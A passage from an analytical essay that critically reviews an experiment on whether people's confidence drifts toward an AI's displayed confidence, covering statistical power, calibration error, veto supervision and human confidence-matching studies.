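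Comparing how much each person changed is more sensitive, because it removes stable differences between people. The published statistics allow a rough estimate of how much more. The test of the change from the baseline stage to the AI stage gave t = 9.142, where t is the average change divided by the uncertainty in that average. On the same scale as Cohen's d, the standard deviation of individual changes was therefore about

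0.421 × √270 / 9.142 ≈ 0.76.

A comparison of these changes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the observers and the others of about 0.40 × 0.76 ≈ 0.30. Three invented cases, all consistent with the average shift of about 0.42, show what this means:

| Shift among observers | Shift in the other two groups | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | Almost certain |
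| 0.22 | 0.52 | About 80% |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | About one in three |

If the gap had not shrunk at all among observers, the researchers would almost certainly have found a significant interaction. The null result is therefore fairly good evidence that the gap shrank among observers too, which partly supports the paper's conclusion. It is much weaker evidence that the gap shrank equally in every role. If it had shrunk only 60% as much among observers as among the others, the experiment would probably have missed the difference. The experiment was too small to establish NUS Computing's claim that control did not matter.

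Similar total shifts in confidence could also have different causes. Li and colleagues point out that participants in the peer paradigm had a reason to report higher confidence, because the more confident answer won. Most participants were less confident than the AI, so doing this would have brought them closer to it and looked like alignment. Observers had no such reason. If strategy produced part of the peers' shift, something else must have affected observers more than peers, because both groups moved equally far. The experiment cannot separate strategy from other causes.

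### Would the gap have shrunk without the AI?

Every participant in the AI stage worked with the same AI. The experiment had no group that answered all 120 questions alone and none that saw an AI with a different average confidence. This limits the experiment more than the size of the groups does, because it affects the main finding as well as the comparison between roles.

The missing groups matter because most people started with lower confidence than the AI's. Even in the AI stage, only 25 of the 270 participants had an average self-confidence above the AI's 80.40%. Anything that made people more confident, such as getting used to the task, would therefore have narrowed the gap between their confidence and the AI's for most of them, whether or not they paid attention to the AI's confidence.

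Li and colleagues checked several alternative explanations, including that people became more confident because they got better at the task. Accuracy did not change significantly over the three stages (p = 0.874). With 270 people answering 40 questions per stage, the test should have detected an average improvement of about two percentage points, so it rules out a large one. People may still have become more confident with practice without becoming more accurate.

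They also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their gap, either in the AI stage (r = −0.071) or in the follow-up stage (r = −0.058). A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. More accurate people were not noticeably closer to the AI's confidence. But these correlations are based on where people's confidence ended up, so they are weak evidence of whose confidence moved the most.

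To test whether the AI simply raised everyone's confidence, Li and colleagues looked at individual participants. Some who had started out more confident than the AI became less confident, while others who had started out less confident than the AI became more so. The researchers argue that this rules out a general rise. It does show that not everyone's confidence rose. But even without an AI, a person whose ratings were unusually high in one stage will tend to give lower ratings in the next, because the high ratings were partly due to chance (regression to the mean). To show that the AI made confident people less confident, the researchers would need to show that their ratings fell further than those of similar people who had not seen it.

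The questions are another possible cause. The baseline, AI and follow-up stages each used a different set of 40 questions. All participants answered the same three sets, and only the order within each stage varied. If the profiles in the AI stage happened to look more clear-cut, people would have been more confident in that stage regardless of the AI. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the difficulty of the questions within each stage. The stable accuracy suggests that the three sets were about equally hard, but the questions in the AI stage could still have looked easier.

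The gap grew a little in the follow-up stage, after the AI disappeared, and this partial reversal is the strongest evidence for the AI's influence. If people had simply become more confident with practice, the gap should have kept shrinking or levelled off. A plot of the gap across the experiment also shows it dropping in the AI stage. A difference between the question sets could produce the same pattern, but the AI's influence is the more natural explanation, especially as it also accounts for why some of the shift remained.

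Two more groups would have made the case much stronger. A group that answered the same three sets of questions without an AI would have shown how much the gap changes anyway. A group with an AI whose confidence averaged, say, 65% would have been an even better test, because people who start at 75% should become less confident if they align with the AI, but more confident if the change comes from practice. NUS Computing says that people pick up an AI's low confidence as well as its high confidence. The experiment could not test this because, although the AI was less confident on some questions, it was not unsure on average.

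### How far the participants resembled real observers

The observers in this experiment studied each profile, predicted the person's income and rated their confidence before the AI's answer appeared. Li and colleagues needed this rating to measure self-confidence, and they make clear that it played no part in the decision. But it also made the observers' work very similar to everyone else's. On each question, people in all three paradigms did the same thing until they had given the rating that the researchers analysed, so the paradigms differed only in what had happened after the AI's answers on earlier questions.

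This makes it less surprising that the paradigms produced similar results. It also limits how far the findings apply to someone who watches an AI approve loans and never writes down what she would have decided herself. She may have no clear opinion about most cases, and so no confidence in her own answer for the AI to influence. Or the AI might influence her more, because she does not have to form her own view first. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

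The observers also had a different financial incentive, because their bonus in the AI stage depended on their own accuracy and the AI's errors didn't affect it. In the other paradigms, an AI error could lead someone to a wrong final decision. The bonus was very hard for anyone to earn, since it required more than 90% accuracy, or at least 37 correct answers out of 40. Someone who always followed the AI advisor would have got 32, and the average participant working alone got about 26. The incentive may still have affected how hard people tried, particularly those without feedback, who couldn't tell how far they were from earning the bonus.

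The observers could not intervene, and nobody held them responsible for letting a bad decision pass, so the results apply most directly to people without a veto.

The task also carried little risk and required no specialist knowledge, and Li and colleagues caution that the results might differ in medical imaging or investment. The AI expressed its confidence only as a number, while chatbots often use words. Its accuracy was fixed at 80%, well above the participants' own. Participants might have disregarded the confidence of an AI less accurate than they were, but the experiment did not include one.

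## Does the shift make people better or worse judges of their own accuracy?

When a person's self-confidence shifts towards an AI's average confidence, it can move closer to their real accuracy or further from it, depending on how accurate they are and how confident they were at first. Li and colleagues therefore also examined people's calibration and how it related to the quality of joint decisions.

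### Expected calibration error

Li and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts a person's answers into bins by how confident she was, then compares her average confidence in each bin with the share of those answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these differences, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

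Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all the bins. Li and colleagues used four bins of equal width. Suppose that Ana answers 40 questions and the bins divide the range from 50% to 100%:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–62.5% | 8 | 55% | 4 (50%) | 5 points |
| 62.5–75% | 12 | 70% | 9 (75%) | 5 points |
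| 75–87.5% | 10 | 80% | 6 (60%) | 20 points |
| 87.5–100% | 10 | 95% | 7 (70%) | 25 points |

ECE = (8 × 5 + 12 × 5 + 10 × 20 + 10 × 25) / 40 = 13.75 percentage points

A perfectly calibrated person would have an ECE of 0 over a very long run of questions. Ana's average confidence is 75.75% and she is right 65% of the time, a simple gap of 10.75 points. Her ECE is higher because her underconfidence in the 62.5–75% bin does not cancel her overconfidence elsewhere. The ECE is always at least as large as the simple gap.

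An ECE based on only 40 answers is noisy. With ten answers in a bin, chance can easily move the share that are correct by 10 or 15 points. Even a perfectly calibrated person who spread her answers evenly over the four bins would typically have an ECE of about 10 points.

### Who gets better and who gets worse

Suppose Ana and a second participant, Ben, are both right 64% of the time, close to the average in the experiment. After they work with the AI, whose confidence averages 80.4%, their own confidence moves towards that level.

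| | Self-confidence | Distance from the AI's confidence | Distance from own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana before | 70% | 10.4 points | 6 points |
| Ana after | 76% | 4.4 points | 12 points |
| Ben before | 90% | 9.6 points | 26 points |
| Ben after | 86% | 5.6 points | 22 points |

Ana is now worse calibrated and Ben better calibrated, although he is still much more overconfident than she is. Both moved towards the AI's average confidence, which is well above their accuracy. Ana's confidence is therefore further from her accuracy than before, and Ben's is closer to his.

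Li and colleagues divide participants into four types on this basis. The table below shows the number of each type in the AI stage and in the follow-up stage, along with the correlation between ECE and the gap from the AI's average confidence, adjusted for differences in accuracy.

| Type | Self-confidence | Number in AI stage | Correlation | Number in follow-up stage | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
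| A | Above own accuracy and above the AI's confidence | 25 | 0.985 | 29 | 0.952 |
| B | Above own accuracy but below the AI's confidence | 201 | −0.797 | 194 | −0.722 |
| C | Below own accuracy but above the AI's confidence | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| D | Below own accuracy and below the AI's confidence | 44 | 0.313 | 47 | 0.379 |

Ana belongs to type B and Ben to type A. Nobody belonged to type C, which required an accuracy above 80.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that alignment worsens calibration for type B and can improve it for types A and D. An underconfident person benefits only up to a point, because she becomes overconfident if her confidence rises past her accuracy.

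The reasoning is sound, but the correlations add little evidence for it because they partly result from calculating both measures from the same confidence score. Ana's accuracy and the AI's confidence are 16.4 points apart, so as long as her confidence lies between them, each point it moves toward the AI's confidence takes it a point further from her accuracy. If ECE were simply the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation would be exactly −1 for type B and exactly +1 for types A and D.

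The reported correlations are weaker because ECE also reflects luck and differences between bins. This probably matters most for type D, where many people's confidence may have been close to their accuracy, so that ECE mostly reflected these other factors. Correlations in the baseline stage, before anyone had seen the AI, should have the same signs.

The counts also do not show how many people got worse. They cover only the AI stage, and a type B participant could have been just as overconfident at baseline. Comparing each person's ECE before and after seeing the AI would test this directly, but Li and colleagues report no such comparison. About three-quarters of participants were type B, and the average gap from the AI's confidence shrank by roughly 2 points, so average calibration probably worsened by a similar amount or less. NUS Computing's statement that alignment "often made people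 less calibrated" is a reasonable inference, but the experiment did not measure this directly.

An experiment that did compare people's calibration before and after they saw an AI's confidence found an improvement. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images with feedback on the true answer and another 100 with an AI's prediction after each judgement, then took a test without either. The AI was about 94% accurate, and the researchers showed its predictions in one of three ways:

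- **Cautious probabilities:** the model's original output, which was less certain than its accuracy justified.
- **Well-calibrated probabilities:** the same output adjusted to match the model's accuracy, which put over 80% of images at 10% or below or at 90% or above.
- **Categories:** only "blast" or "non-blast".

Participants were right about 70% of the time but gave extreme probabilities in almost half of their early answers. Only the cautious display improved their calibration, cutting their expected calibration error by 4.6 points. This supports Li and colleagues' suggestion that a less confident AI could help overconfident people. It is also better evidence of an effect than their own experiment, because this study had a comparison group that saw only categories, not probabilities.

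The participants also resembled Li and colleagues' observers, since they gave their own judgement and then simply saw the AI's. But the display showing high certainty did not noticeably worsen their calibration. Their confidence may already have been too high for the display to raise it much, whereas most of Li and colleagues' participants were less confident than the AI.

### Were more accurate people still more confident?

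Li and colleagues make another argument that calibration deteriorated. In the baseline stage, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (r = 0.172, p = 0.005). The correlation was only 0.058 (p = 0.342) in the AI stage and 0.025 (p = 0.688) in the follow-up stage. They conclude that working with the AI disrupted the link between accuracy and self-confidence.

This conclusion goes too far, because a significant correlation and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. *cocor*, a paper on software for comparing correlations, describes this mistake as a common fallacy and explains that the difference needs its own test. Li and colleagues do not report one. Fisher's method, which *Testing the Magnitude of Correlations Across Experimental Conditions* describes, converts each correlation to a scale that makes the two easier to compare. With 270 people,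 it gives

z = (0.1737 − 0.0581) / √(1/267 + 1/267) ≈ 1.34,

which corresponds to p ≈ 0.18. By the usual standard, z would have to reach 1.96. The drop from the baseline stage to the follow-up stage gives z ≈ 1.7, which also falls short.

This comparison is rough because it treats the two correlations as coming from different people. A proper test would require knowing how strongly people's scores in one stage predicted their scores in the next, which Li and colleagues do not report. That test would probably give a slightly higher z, but the drop could easily still be due to chance.

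The correlation between participants' confidence and accuracy was weak from the start, partly because they did not differ much in accuracy. Their scores over 120 questions had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and luck alone would produce about 4.4. The correlation is also an incomplete test of calibration, because it would stay the same if everyone became 10 points more confident, even though most people would then be more overconfident.

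### What happened to joint decisions

Poor calibration can do harm only if self-confidence affects a decision. With an AI advisor, self-confidence affects whether a person accepts the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point in participants' initial confidence rating was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI recommendation that conflicted with their own answer. Under the peer paradigm, self-confidence directly determines whose answer is used.

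In each paradigm, Li and colleagues counted how often the final decision was wrong although the person's own answer had been right, and how often it was wrong although the AI's had been right. The table shows how these two frequencies and overall accuracy correlated with participants' ECE in the AI stage.

| Outcome | AI as advisor | AI as peer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong, final decision wrong | 0.335 | 0.573 |
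| Person right, AI wrong, final decision wrong | −0.234 | 0.333 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | −0.215 | −0.425 |

All six correlations are statistically significant. With an AI advisor, poorly calibrated people more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, and less often gave up a right answer when it was wrong. Li and colleagues argue that most of them were overconfident and so kept their own answers. Since the AI was right much more often than they were, this hurt their accuracy more than it helped. Among peers, poor calibration went with more failures of both kinds, which suggests that the peers' confidence gave the rule no basis for choosing between their answers.

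Differences in accuracy could explain some of this. If two people are equally confident, the less accurate one is more overconfident. She also has more wrong answers to stick to and fewer right ones to give up, which could produce the whole pattern for advisors even if calibration made no difference. Li and colleagues adjusted for accuracy in their analysis of the four types, but they do not report doing so here. Among peers, low accuracy could not explain why poor calibration went with more discarded right answers, because a less accurate person has fewer right answers for the rule to discard.

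Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to judge whether people in photographs were over 21, and randomly chose some of the participants to see an AI's estimates. They measured each participant's accuracy and calibration separately, using photographs judged without the AI. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average. Among participants of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more. Overconfident participants missed the most benefit on photographs where the AI was right, as Li and colleagues' explanation predicts.

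The evidence from experts is weaker. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), by one of Caplin's co-authors, applied the same approach to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. It again found that, among people of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated gained more from AI, by about 0.5 points per standard deviation (p = 0.026). But when Martin measured calibration with a ten-bin ECE, the association was no longer significant (p = 0.238). Neither study randomly assigned people to be well or poorly calibrated, so well-calibrated people may also differ in other ways that help them use AI.

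Li and colleagues could not have found any such consequences among observers, because the AI's answer always took effect. The final decisions were 80% accurate however badly calibrated the observers became.

### When calibration would matter to a supervisor with a veto

If observers gained a veto, their confidence could affect the outcome. Suppose that a supervisor with the participants' average accuracy of 63.85% watches an AI that is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

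- AI right, supervisor wrong: 0.80 × 0.3615 = 28.9% of cases
- Supervisor right, AI wrong: 0.20 × 0.6385 = 12.8% of cases

She is therefore right in 12.8 / (12.8 + 28.9) ≈ 31% of disagreements. If she overrides the AI every time they disagree, she corrects about 13 of its errors in every 100 cases but replaces 29 of its right answers with wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 63.85%, which is her own accuracy, because the final answer is always hers.

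She would probably have been worse off in the experiment, because people and the AI tended to make the same errors. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed in about 42% of cases, but people with an AI advisor initially disagreed with it in at most 31%. If their accuracy on these questions was also 63.85%, they were right in at most about 24% of the disagreements.

Overriding the AI can still help if she does it selectively. In any group of cases, overriding every disagreement replaces the AI's accuracy with hers, so it helps only where she is more accurate. Suppose that 30 of every 100 cases are clear to her and she gets 90% of them right, while she gets about 53% of the other 70 right. Her overall accuracy is still 63.85%. Suppose also that the AI is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case, and that she overrides it when she disagrees and is more than 80% confident.

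| Confidence on clear cases | Confidence on unclear cases | ECE | What she overrides | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | About 0 | Disagreements on clear cases | 83% |
| 64% | 64% | About 0 | Nothing | 80% |
| 95% | 85% | About 24 points | Every disagreement | 64% |

Good calibration is not enough to make a supervisor's veto useful. If she is right about 64% of the time and 64% confident in every judgment, she is almost perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her choose which decisions to override. She also needs to be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, which *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) calls metacognitive sensitivity. Even then, she can be too confident overall. If she is 95% confident on clear cases and 85% confident on unclear ones, she can tell them apart, but she is so confident that she overrides the AI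 on both.

Alignment could therefore make a veto more harmful. A person who is right 64% of the time but whose confidence has moved close to the AI's 80% will feel about as reliable as the AI, and may think she should override it in many of their disagreements. The average shift of about 2 points would change her choice only in borderline cases, and Li and colleagues did not test whether it changed anyone's choices.

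They also did not report whether individual participants were more confident when they were right. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, people who saw the AI's probabilities got no better at telling blasts from other cells than people who saw only its categories. The cautious display made people less certain overall, but there was no sign that it helped them tell which cells deserved more certainty. An AI may therefore improve people's ECE without helping them choose when to override it.

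Experienced professionals can also find this choice difficult. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations in bail decisions. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. All the judges made the final decision themselves, so they were closer to people with an AI advisor than to supervisors with a veto, but people in either role have to work out when they know better than the machine.

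All these calculations treat every error as equally harmful. If failing to stop a bad decision does ten times as much harm as blocking a good one, an override is worthwhile whenever the supervisor has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right, or about 9%. With a 31% chance, she should override the AI every time they disagree, even though more of the final decisions will be wrong.

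## Why would watching alone change how sure people are of themselves?

The observers in Li and colleagues' experiment had nothing to gain by matching the AI, because their confidence affected no decision and earned them no bonus. If their self-confidence still moved towards the AI's, there are at least four possible reasons. They may have absorbed the AI's certainty, as people often do from each other. They may have felt as sure as before but started using the confidence slider the way the AI seemed to. They may have judged their own accuracy by how often the AI agreed with them. Or watching the AI perform well may have made the task look easier than it is.

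The reason confidence ratings change matters when the supervisor can override the AI. A supervisor who feels surer of herself may override it more often, while one who has only changed how she uses the confidence scale should override it as often as before.

### How confidence spreads between people

Li and colleagues took their hypothesis from research on pairs of people, whose average confidence tends to converge over many decisions. Psychologists call this confidence matching and often attribute it to deliberate or unconscious imitation.

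Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, describe an experiment that Dan Bang and colleagues published in 2017. Each participant answered alone and then saw a partner's answer and confidence, and the computer took the more confident answer as the joint decision. Partners' confidence ratings were more similar than when people worked alone.

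These participants had a good reason to align their confidence levels. If one partner habitually says 90% and the other 65%, the first decides everything, even when she is guessing. If both use similar levels, each gets her way when she is unusually sure. This works best when they are equally able, because similar confidence levels hide any difference in how often they are right.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2022), in *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, removed this incentive to align by leaving out the joint decision. Participants made perceptual judgements alone in the first and third phases. In the second, they saw a partner's answer and confidence, watched the partner revise both in real time, and then gave their own final answer. According to Blanchard and colleagues, confidence aligned almost immediately. Li and colleagues add that the partner's influence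 could persist when people went back to working alone, as the AI's influence did in their own experiment.

Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that aligning confidence is useful even without a joint decision. Some people sound sure about everything, so a partner can't learn anything about a particular case from their confidence. Once two people express the same average confidence, the remaining differences are a better guide to how hard each case is.

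This is a close but inexact human precedent for watching an AI. Participants could change their answers after seeing their partner's, so they were more like people with an AI advisor than observers. Two people can also adjust their confidence toward each other's, while an AI's average confidence stays fixed. Blanchard and colleagues report that even between people, the less confident partner's confidence typically rises more than the other's falls. If people respond to an AI in the same way, a confident AI will shift their confidence more than a hesitant one.

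In Blanchard and colleagues' own experiment, 210 students in 105 pairs answered general knowledge questions. In one condition, they saw their partner's answer and confidence for five seconds and then answered the same question again. Their confidence rose by 3.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on how confident the two partners generally were. It did not rise when students answered twice without a partner. Accuracy also rose, by 4.6 to 8.7 points, so the added confidence was largely deserved. The experiment does not show whether this added confidence carries over to the next question, which is what Li and colleagues measured.

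### How someone else's confidence could enter a decision

*Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* (Esmaily et al., 2023) proposes a mechanism that would produce this carry-over. In two studies, with 12 and 15 people, participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. They did this first alone and then with partners they believed were in a nearby room, but who were actually simulated by a computer. As in Bang's experiment, the more confident answer became the joint decision.

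With a highly confident partner, people became more confident and answered faster, but were no more accurate. Ordinary decision models have trouble explaining this, because in them a change in confidence usually comes with a change in accuracy.

Esmaily and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which two accumulators collect evidence, one for "left" and one for "right". The accumulators inhibit each other, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. Confidence is the average gap between the winner and the loser while the dots are visible. The partner's confidence on the previous trial adds the same extra input to both accumulators. Both then rise faster, so the decision comes sooner. In simulations the gap between them also widens, which means higher confidence. Accuracy stays the same because the extra input favours neither side.

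The model fitted the second study's data better than three alternatives, including one in which a confident partner lowers the threshold. Esmaily and colleagues also connected two simulated decision makers, one confident and one not, and found that their confidence converged. This adds little support, because the researchers had designed the model so that one influenced the other.

The studies also measured people's pupils, which tend to be larger when a person is uncertain. If participants had only been imitating their partner's ratings, the partner should have made no difference to pupil size. In both studies, pupils were larger between trials with an unconfident partner, which suggests that people really felt less sure. But pupils also widen with effort and arousal. Under this decision rule, a participant with an unconfident partner decides more of the outcomes, and that responsibility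 might be enough to widen her pupils.

The model doesn't require a joint decision, so it could apply to observers. It is less clear whether it applies to their task, because the dots were on screen for half a second, while someone predicting a worker's income can take time to read his profile and reason about it.

### Feeling surer or using the numbers differently

People may use the same confidence slider differently, so a decent hunch that Ana rates at 70% may be 80% to someone else. After seeing an AI display numbers around 80% for 40 questions, Ana may start rating her own hunches at 80% too, without feeling any surer. Conversation has a similar effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which pairs mostly used phrases such as "that was a wild guess" rather than numbers, and expressed their confidence in increasingly similar ways.

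This explanation fits the finding that people's confidence moved toward the AI's from both above and below, since people could learn to raise or lower their ratings, for example by saying 80% where they used to say 90%. It also fits the finding that some of the shift lasted after the AI was gone. Li and colleagues measured only ratings, so they could not tell whether people felt differently or only reported their confidence differently.

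In *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025) tried to make this distinction. They ran two experiments, with 29 and 59 people, who mostly judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Everyone worked with two computer-generated partners, presented as past participants. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one averaged about 67% confidence and the other about 92%.

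Participants rated their confidence before they saw anything from the partner. On a third of trials, they did not see the partner's answer and could instead take a second, easier look at the same problem before finalising their choice. The only drawback of a second look was the time it took, so a person who privately felt sure had little reason to ask for it. Friedemann and colleagues used these requests to measure how confident people really felt.

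Each participant completed two sessions on different days, under different rules. In one, participants saw their partner's answers but made no joint decision and received no feedback, which is close to an observer's position. In the other, the more confident answer became the joint decision and everyone received feedback, as in the peer paradigm with real-time feedback. The table lists the results of the first experiment, then the second.

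| | No joint decision, no feedback | More confident answer wins, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in stated confidence between the two partners | 4.5 and 5.7 points higher with the confident one | 7.4 and 7.5 points higher with the confident one |
| Requests for a second look with the confident partner | Fewer (p = 0.09 and 0.10) | Slightly more (p = 0.25 and 0.41) |
| Did the partner affect requests at the same level of stated confidence? | No sign of it (p = 0.40 and 0.48) | Yes (p < 0.05 and p < 0.01) |

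The partners were 25 points apart, and people's confidence ratings in the observer-like session moved by about a fifth of that difference. Their behavior tended to match their ratings, as they asked for fewer second looks when they reported more confidence. When the more confident answer became the joint decision, their ratings moved further, but their requests for second looks did not change to match. In that case, they seem to have adjusted the confidence they reported to keep their influence over the decision.

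The evidence that observers' feelings changed is only suggestive. The change in requests in the observer-like session was not significant in either experiment, but it went in the same direction in both, and combining the two results gives p ≈ 0.02. The direct test of whether requests responded differently in the two sessions was significant in the first experiment and fell just short of significance in the second (p = 0.08). The first result is weaker than the paper states, because the reported F(1,28) = 4.8 corresponds to p ≈ 0.04, not p < 0.01.

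The researchers also paid people in the observer-like session for accurate confidence ratings, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This is a weak safeguard against people changing their ratings without feeling any more or less sure, because a small change adds very little to the expected penalty. Someone with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.2125 if she says 75%. The requests for a second look are therefore much better evidence of what people felt than the payment scheme is.

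In Li and colleagues' experiment, strategy may likewise explain part of the peers' shift in reported self-confidence, while observers may have come to feel differently about themselves. But Friedemann and colleagues' participants thought they were dealing with people, and the two sessions differed in both feedback and the joint decision, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

The first experiment does offer a clue about feedback. Partners influenced requests more when people did the observer-like session first. Those who did it second had already received feedback on the same task, so they knew how well they performed and had less need for a partner's confidence as a guide. Similarly, alignment was weaker among Li and colleagues' participants who received real-time feedback.

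The partner's confidence changed how sure people were overall, but it did not affect how well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. With either partner, a person's confidence in a randomly chosen right answer was higher than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 66% of the time, where chance is 50%.

### Learning from how often the AI agrees

Ana may also treat the AI's answers as evidence about herself. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016) note that a person deciding whether to take an umbrella can look at the sky or check whether people in the street are carrying umbrellas. If Ana gets no feedback, the AI's answers are her only outside evidence of this second kind. If the AI seems competent and usually agrees with her, she may conclude that she is good at the task.

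Suppose that the AI is right 80% of the time, Ana is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, people with an AI advisor initially agreed with it at least 69% of the time. Setting 0.2 + 0.6p equal to 0.69 gives p ≈ 0.82, so someone who reasoned this way would conclude that she was right 82% of the time. The average participant was right about 64% of the time. The estimate is too high because people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, and without feedback people can't tell whether they and the AI are both right or both wrong.

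Participants probably didn't solve this equation, but a vague sense that "it usually agrees with me" would push their confidence in the same direction. The explanation also covers people who started out too confident. Someone who thought she was right 90% of the time should have expected 74% agreement, so 69% would have been slightly disappointing. Both kinds of people would therefore move towards 82%, which is close to the AI's average confidence of 80.4%, so this experiment can hardly distinguish someone who copies the AI's confidence from someone who infers her own accuracy from its agreement.

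The agreement explanation also accounts for the effect of feedback, because participants who know their own scores don't need to estimate them from the AI's answers.

Agreement cannot explain Friedemann and colleagues' results. Their two partners were equally accurate and so agreed with participants about equally often, but people still reported more confidence with the confident partner. Agreement may add to the effect, but displayed confidence also has an effect of its own, at least when people think it comes from a person.

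A person's beliefs about machines can also lower her confidence. *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment by Rémi Sanchez and colleagues in which 14 people judged moving dots, rated their confidence, saw a partner's answer and could switch to it. They were less confident when they believed the partner was a machine than when they believed it was a person, although their accuracy was the same and the partners performed equally well. Sanchez suspects that people assumed the machine was better and lowered their confidence so that they would be readier to follow it. An observer cannot switch answers, so she would have less reason to do this. Most of Li and colleagues' participants started out less confident than the AI, and the average gap still shrank, so if they did feel humbled by the AI, something else must have outweighed that effect.

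### The illusion of having learned a skill

Watching can make people overrate themselves even when the performer expresses no confidence. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 people. In the first, 1,003 people imagined trying to pull a tablecloth off a table without disturbing the dishes. Those who watched a video of the trick 20 times rated their chance of success at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.1 for those who watched it once. Spending the same extra time reading instructions or just thinking made no significant difference.

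The next three experiments compared what people predicted with how they actually performed.

| Task | Predicted score after watching once | Predicted score after 20 times | Actual score after watching once | Actual score after 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (0–100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Doing the moonwalk (rated 1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (0–100%) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

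Repeated watching raised people's predictions of their own performance in all three tasks but did not significantly improve performance in any of them. The data are consistent with a small real benefit, up to about 5 points at darts and 7 in the tracing game, but people predicted improvements of 9 and 11 points.

The last two experiments looked for the cause. When Kardas and O'Brien cropped the tablecloth video to show the dishes but not the performer's movements, watching it 20 times no longer made people feel they had learned significantly more. People had to see the steps, not just repeated success, to feel that they were learning.

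In the sixth experiment, museum visitors watched someone juggle bowling pins 20 times. Some then held the pins for a minute but were not allowed to juggle them. Their rating of how much they had learned dropped from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. The rating hardly changed among people who instead wrote an explanation of the technique or read the pins' weight and dimensions. Nobody had tried to juggle, so failure did not cause the drop. Kardas and O'Brien conclude that viewers learn what a skill looks like but overlook what it feels like to perform, and that holding the pins gave them some of this information.

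The illusion is a poor explanation for Li and colleagues' findings. The illusion would only raise confidence, but some participants who started above the AI's level became less confident. Chance could account for part of that drop. The participants also saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, much like people watching the cropped video. They had answered 40 questions alone before they encountered the AI, which gave them far more experience of the task than people get from holding a bowling pin.

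The effect of watching could matter more for a developer who supervises a coding agent. She sees the commands it runs and the changes it makes, and might come to believe that she could have written the program herself. That belief is self-confidence in the operator's sense. Kardas and O'Brien studied physical skills, so their experiments don't show whether the same happens with programming or other mental work.

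### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Testing an AI that gave the same answers but averaged 65% confidence would rule out practice as the cause of the shift. It would also help distinguish between the explanations, which predict different responses to that AI. The explanations also make different predictions for an AI that shows no confidence. The table assumes that Ana averages 75% confidence when she works alone. In the last column, she works with the original AI but places private bets instead of rating her confidence.

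| Explanation | AI that averages 65% | AI that shows no confidence | Private bets in place of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| She absorbs the AI's certainty | She becomes less sure | No shift | Bets shift too |
| She copies its use of the scale | Her ratings fall | No shift | Bets stay the same |
| She infers her accuracy from agreement | No fall, perhaps a rise | A rise, if she thinks the AI is accurate | Bets shift too |
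| Watching makes the task look easy | A rise | A rise | Bets shift too |

A researcher could use bets to test Ana's confidence by offering her a choice between winning $1 if her answer is right and entering a lottery with a 75% chance of winning $1. If she rates her confidence at 80% but prefers the lottery, her rating probably doesn't reflect how sure she feels. Pescetelli and colleagues used wagers on visual decisions, but the partners in each pair shared their wagers with each other. People can copy a partner's wagers just as they can copy confidence ratings, so a test of private feelings needs bets that nobody else sees.

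Friedemann and colleagues came closest to running the first and third comparisons. They used a less confident partner for the first and requests for a second look, instead of bets, for the third. Their results favour a real change in how sure people felt over a change only in how they used the numbers, but the partners were supposedly human.

In the blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, people's calibration improved when they saw a real AI's cautious probabilities, but not when they saw only its categories. If only agreement with the AI mattered, the categories should have worked about as well. But people may simply have learned from the cautious probabilities to use the middle of the scale, and the experiment had no bets or other behaviour that would show whether they felt less sure.

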